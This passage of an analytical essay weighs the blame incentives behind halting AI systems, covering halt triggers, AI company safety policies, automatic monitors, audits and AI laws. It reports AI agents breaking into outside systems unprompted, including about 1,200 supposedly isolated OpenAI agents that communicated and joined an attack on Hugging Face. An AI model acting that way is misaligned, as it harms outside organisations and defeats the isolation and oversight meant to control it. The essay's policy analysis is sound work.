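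They mainly argue against what they call nonproliferation, which means limiting who can have powerful AI, for instance through licences, export controls or bans on publicly available models. They say such rules would leave a few companies in control of powerful AI. If thousands of products then relied on the same model, one flaw in it would expose them all, much as computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Only researchers at those companies would have the access needed to study the risks. And if a powerful model leaked, a society that had relied on restrictions would have few other defences.

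The model can include this objection. If a restriction itself creates a chance s of a disaster as bad as the one it prevents, it reduces expected harm only when:

p > C/H + s

With a harm threshold of 1% and s at 0.5%, the restriction is worthwhile only when p is above 1.5%. If s is larger than p, no restriction is worthwhile.

Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept this calculation, because they think nobody can estimate p for AI catastrophes. There are no similar past events to count, as there are for car accidents, and no precise theory, as there is for poker. Forecasters' guesses often differ by a factor of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their objections are a good reason to distrust any exact harm threshold for the worst AI disasters. But a leader still has to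 choose whether to continue, and refusing to estimate the risk does not make continuing safe. For narrower dangers, companies can measure, for example, how often a model oversteps its instructions in tests.

The objection is also much stronger against some halts than others. A law that stopped all but three companies from training large models would concentrate power, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear. A company that suspended one of its own faulty models would not, because customers can usually switch to another developer's. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves cite the circuit breakers that followed the 2010 "Flash Crash" as a good example of regulating a new danger. These are short, limited halts that suspend trading when prices move too violently. Narayanan and Kapoor also support early warning systems and rules that require companies to report failures.

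Since their 2025 essay, AI agents have broken into other organisations' systems without anyone asking them to. These break-ins make it harder to treat AI only as a tool that people control. They do not refute the essay's argument about concentration, because a world that depended on two or three models would have more to lose if one of them misbehaved.

### What outsiders can infer from a halt

Whether a particular AI system should be halted depends on how dangerous it is, how much of that danger a halt would remove and what would be lost by halting it. Even if AI leaders have an incentive to wait too long, a leader with that incentive can still be right to continue, just as PG&E could be right to cut the power when it had a financial reason to do so.

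The incentive does affect how much outsiders can learn from a leader's choice. If the head of the AI company has a blame threshold of 20% and keeps the service on, customers learn only that the head puts the chance of disaster below 20%. They would want it switched off at 1%, so the decision should not reassure them much. If the head does halt the service, that is a sign of serious danger, because fear of blame would have prevented a halt at any estimate below 20%.

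When the incentives are reversed, a halt is weaker evidence about the danger than a decision to continue. A leader with a blame threshold of 0.2% would halt over dangers too small to justify it, and would continue only if the system seemed very safe. The officials who ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 probably had a low blame threshold, so their order is weak evidence that the model was dangerous. OpenAI's decision to hold back its largest training run is somewhat better evidence, because OpenAI itself stood to lose from the delay, though the break-in a few weeks earlier had made caution easier to defend.

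## Ways to offset the two effects

The head of the AI company keeps the service on because halting it brings more blame than running a 10% risk of disaster. The company could change this incentive by deciding in advance what would trigger a halt, protecting people who halt the service in good faith, or making continued operation depend on approval. It could also keep records that let others judge the decision later, or halt only part of the service. Aviation and heavy industry have long used some of these remedies, and AI companies have begun to try versions of all of them.

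### Triggers fixed in advance

Suppose the company had announced in January that it would switch the service off if the system twice tried to get into outside computers. When that happens, a head who halts is only keeping a promise, which lowers A, the blame for halting. A head who continues is breaking one, which raises B, the blame if a disaster follows. Breaking the promise may also bring some blame, D, whether or not anything goes wrong. The expected blame for continuing is then pB + D, and the blame threshold becomes:

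(A − D) / B

If A falls from 1 to 0.5 and B rises from 5 to 10, the threshold is 5% when D is zero and 1%, the same as the harm threshold, when D is 0.4. A trigger therefore works much better if somebody notices when a leader ignores it.

Airline pilots have worked with such a trigger for more than two decades. An approach to a runway is unstable if, below a set height, the aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise outside fixed limits. The pilots should then go around, which means climbing away and trying again. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 4% of approaches are unstable, and only about 3% of those end in a go-around. At those rates, in a million approaches, pilots would go around about 1,200 times and land about 38,800 times despite the rule.

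In *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, Blajev and Curtis (2017) estimate that going around could prevent about half of all accidents, though they admit that the studies behind this figure are somewhat subjective. Even if every pilot obeyed the go-around trigger, it would miss many accidents, because just over half of the landings in which an aircraft ran off the runway followed a stable approach that went wrong only at the end.

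Fear of blame for going around probably does not explain most of the disobedience. Many airlines promise not to punish pilots who go around, so if blame were the main obstacle, far more than 3% of unstable approaches should end in a go-around. A survey of 2,340 pilots suggests that they continue because they are confident of landing safely. They had little awareness of the risk of a landing accident and did not consider the limits realistic. Nearly every unstable approach ends in a safe landing, so pilots learn from experience that they can ignore the rule, much as near misses made people less careful in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments.

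Blame still matters, because pilots seem to face so little of it for continuing. Blajev and Curtis found managers generally disengaged from the problem. They took it as a sign of this that their survey of managers drew 880 visits but only 164 completed answers, though busy managers ignore many surveys. In the model, D is close to zero. The report recommends that airlines follow up every landing from an unstable approach without punishing anyone, which would at least make pilots explain themselves. It also recommends automatic warnings, which might help more than any other measure because they leave less to the pilots' judgement.

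Some of the pilots' confidence may be justified. Crews reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. Blajev and Curtis accept that pilots should go around only when landing is riskier, and that current guidelines may encourage go-arounds from approaches with very little risk. The 3% figure shows that pilots routinely ignore the trigger, but not that they should have gone around in all the other 97% of cases.

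### AI companies' promises to halt

An AI company can change a promise it made to itself, whereas pilots can ignore their trigger but not rewrite it. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

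Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Version 3.0 (February 2026), replaced that promise. It recommends safeguards for the whole industry but says Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument about their own, it will wait until its precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is when a leader has the most to lose by halting alone.

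Anthropic (2026) explained that the old thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies did not establish that the risk was high either. By the time these studies ended, more powerful models were available. Anthropic also wrote that governments had acted slowly and that some safeguards for later models might be impossible for one company to build.

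Anthropic argues in the policy that if careful companies pause and careless ones do not, the careless ones will set the pace. The argument is serious, but Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, so it gave up the trigger before facing the hard choice it was meant for. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought fit, but that freedom does not reduce the blame for pausing as a promise would.

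The old policy did have some effect. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons, as a precaution while it was unsure whether its models had passed the threshold. It described the burden as reasonable. Companies probably find it easier to follow a trigger that requires a new safeguard than one that requires them to stop.

When Astra approached the Critical level in August 2026, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) still required the company to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. It did so one day after reaching that conclusion and more than three weeks before confirming that Astra had reached the level.

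But the pause covered only part of the work on Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the framework as a commitment to pause development at the threshold, which sounds like more than OpenAI did. The framework's wording is weaker. It requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders decide what is suitable. It also lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must then announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk.

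In the framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. The company was still rewriting it on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A company that revises its rules while a model is crossing the threshold may improve them, but that is also when it has the strongest reason to make them easier to meet.

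OpenAI's response is more encouraging than the airline figures because the company acted before Astra had done any known harm. But the Hugging Face break-in had given it another reason to be careful, so it is hard to tell how much the framework contributed. Such promises would be more reliable if someone outside the company decided when a model had reached the threshold, and if changes to the rules required several months' notice.

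### Protection for people who stop in good faith

Protection lowers A for the person who halts. California's safety rule for oil refineries, in force since 2017, combines protection with authority. Any worker can refuse a task that could reasonably lead to death or serious injury and can recommend shutting a unit down, but only the qualified operator in charge of the unit can order the shutdown. This limit makes sense because, as Perez explains, stopping a process plant abruptly can cause the release the operator is trying to prevent.

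People do not always use the authority they have. California wrote the rule after a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond. Chevron's workers could already stop work, but the unit kept running while staff tried to deal with a leaking pipe, which then ruptured. About 15,000 people in the area sought medical treatment. The passengers who walked past the trapped man near Boston in February 2026 were also allowed to press the escalator's stop button.

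News coverage of that death may remind other passengers that they can use the button. It may also lead to more needless stops, which can injure riders. One or two accidents are too few to show which effect is larger, because a passenger who presses the button in time seldom makes the news.

The protections AI companies offer mostly cover people who report problems. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation, and does not use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. But version 3.0 of the policy does not require a pause in a close race, so an employee who thinks the company should pause in one may have no breach to report. These protections also do not help a chief executive who is afraid of investors.

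### Making continued operation depend on approval

OpenAI changed the default for some of its research in August 2026. When its monitoring system detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Staff who are unsure would normally leave a system running, but under this rule they are expected to pause it. The rule lowers A, because whoever pauses is doing what the company expects, and it raises D for anyone who lets the activity continue.

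One drawback of automatic monitoring is false alarms. OpenAI also put a monitor on the public version of Astra that automatically stops activity that may be unauthorised, and warned customers that it would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including that of people defending computer networks. If interruptions are frequent, staff and customers will press for a less sensitive monitor, which will let some dangerous activity through.

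A government could apply the same idea to whole models by issuing licences that expire unless it renews them. Suppose the AI company's service had to close for four weeks every year while a regulator reviewed it. At $1 million a week, the review would have to reduce the yearly chance of a $100 million disaster by at least four percentage points to be worth the lost sales:

4 × 1 / 100 = 4%

If the service also helped researchers find cures, the reduction would have to be larger. A regulator could avoid most of this loss by reviewing the service while it ran and closing it only if the company failed to make its case by a deadline.

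Licences would also bring back the excessive caution that critics see in drug regulation. American policy currently leans against licensing. According to Perez, an executive order on advanced AI from June 2026 states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

### Records and audits

Before the company halts, its engineers can write down how likely they think a disaster is. People can then judge the halt by what the company's leaders knew at the time. This should reduce outcome bias but will not eliminate it. Participants in Aiyer and colleagues' experiment knew the odds, and the outcome still changed their ratings.

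An audit after a halt tries to establish whether a disaster was on its way, as inspections of power lines do after a shutoff. In the model, audits raise r, the share of successful halts that people recognise as successful. If each recognised success earns 10 units of credit, raising r from one in ten to one in two lowers the blame threshold from about 16% to about 10%.

Audits can also make good decisions look bad. If a leader halts ten times, each time with a 10% chance of disaster, about nine of the halts will turn out to be needless. An auditor who examined them one by one would report nine mistakes. But the ten halts cost $10 million and prevent an expected $100 million of damage, so the leader was right to order all of them. Auditors should therefore check whether about one in ten such halts prevented a disaster. If the true figure is one in a thousand, the leader has been exaggerating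 the danger.

Anthropic now keeps a similar public record. Every three to six months, it publishes a report on the risks of its models and its reasons for thinking that the benefits justify them. Some reports must also consider whether earlier decisions to use a model inside the company still appear reasonable in light of new information. Hindsight can distort this judgment unless readers can also see what the company knew at the time. The reports mainly explain why Anthropic continued, but a leader who wants credit for a halt needs an equally careful record of the reasons for it.

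Outside reviewers could make such records more believable. Anthropic requires reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, but it does not have to use them unless a report covers a highly capable model and omits details that a safety researcher would consider important. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but that the pilot programme appears much more restrictive. An auditor who cannot run a withheld model is unlikely to find out what it would have done.

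### Smaller halts with conditions for restarting

Halting only the most dangerous work costs less, so it lowers both C, the harm done by halting, and A. Suppose the AI company could remove half the danger by cutting off the system's access to outside networks, at a cost of $100,000. This would be worthwhile if the chance of disaster were above 0.2%. Above 1.8%, though, switching off the whole service would do less expected harm, because the expected loss from the remaining danger would be greater than the extra $900,000 cost of a full shutdown. As with graded health alerts, a leader may choose the milder step when the full one is needed.

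OpenAI's partial pauses in August 2026 worked roughly like this, and the company moved safety research to more secure systems first. Conditions for restarting can make a halt easier for customers and investors to accept, because they can see how it will end. The conditions are less reassuring to everyone else when the company that wants to restart also decides whether it has met them.

A partial halt can also miss the source of the danger. In the July break-in, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from each other found a way to communicate, and 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion into its own systems, but Perez notes that OpenAI took another four days to trace the attack to its agents. Until then, nobody who knew about the attack could switch off the agents responsible.

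### Laws on stopping AI

Unlike a company's own promise to halt, a legal duty also binds the company's rivals. It lowers A as well, since a leader who obeys the law has less to explain to shareholders. Few such duties exist so far. Perez surveyed forty laws, policies and other instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements to stop in only seven. None of the forty fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may run again.

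No American law specifically for AI lets anyone halt a running system, so the government had to use export controls against Fable 5. Members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026 and later proposed other bills that would let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December.

The European Union has gone further by requiring, in its AI Act, that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a stop button or something similar. The act also requires organisations that use such a system to suspend it if they have reason to think it poses certain risks. Perez objects that the act does not specify who may order a suspension, on what evidence, or when the system may restart. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to restrict general-purpose models on the EU market or withdraw them from it, but this would not stop a model's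 maker from training it or using it internally.

Perez proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an AI system at several points, emergency powers over the computing infrastructure it runs on, and guaranteed access to evidence for regulators and independent evaluators. These measures would help when nobody has the authority or means to halt the system. They would do less to address blame, because an official with emergency powers would face the same choice as the head of the AI company and might be just as reluctant to act.

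### Too little blame for needless halts

If people never blamed leaders for needless halts, A would be zero, and a leader who cared only about blame would halt at the slightest sign of danger. In the AI company example, where B is 5, the blame threshold matches the harm threshold of 1% when A is 0.05. The head of the company should therefore still expect a twentieth of the original blame for a halt.

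Several remedies applied together can overcorrect, even if each is sensible alone. If five of them each cut the blame threshold in half, it would fall from 20% to about 0.6%, and the company would halt over some dangers too small to justify halting. Protection for good-faith decisions should cover a leader who recorded the evidence and misjudged it honestly, but not one who halted without evidence or to hurt a competitor.

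Where fear of blame already favours halting, most of these remedies would make unnecessary halts more likely. PG&E, for example, did not need protection from blame for cutting the power in 2019. Requiring it to compensate customers for losses in a shutoff would have given it more reason to leave the power on when the danger was small.
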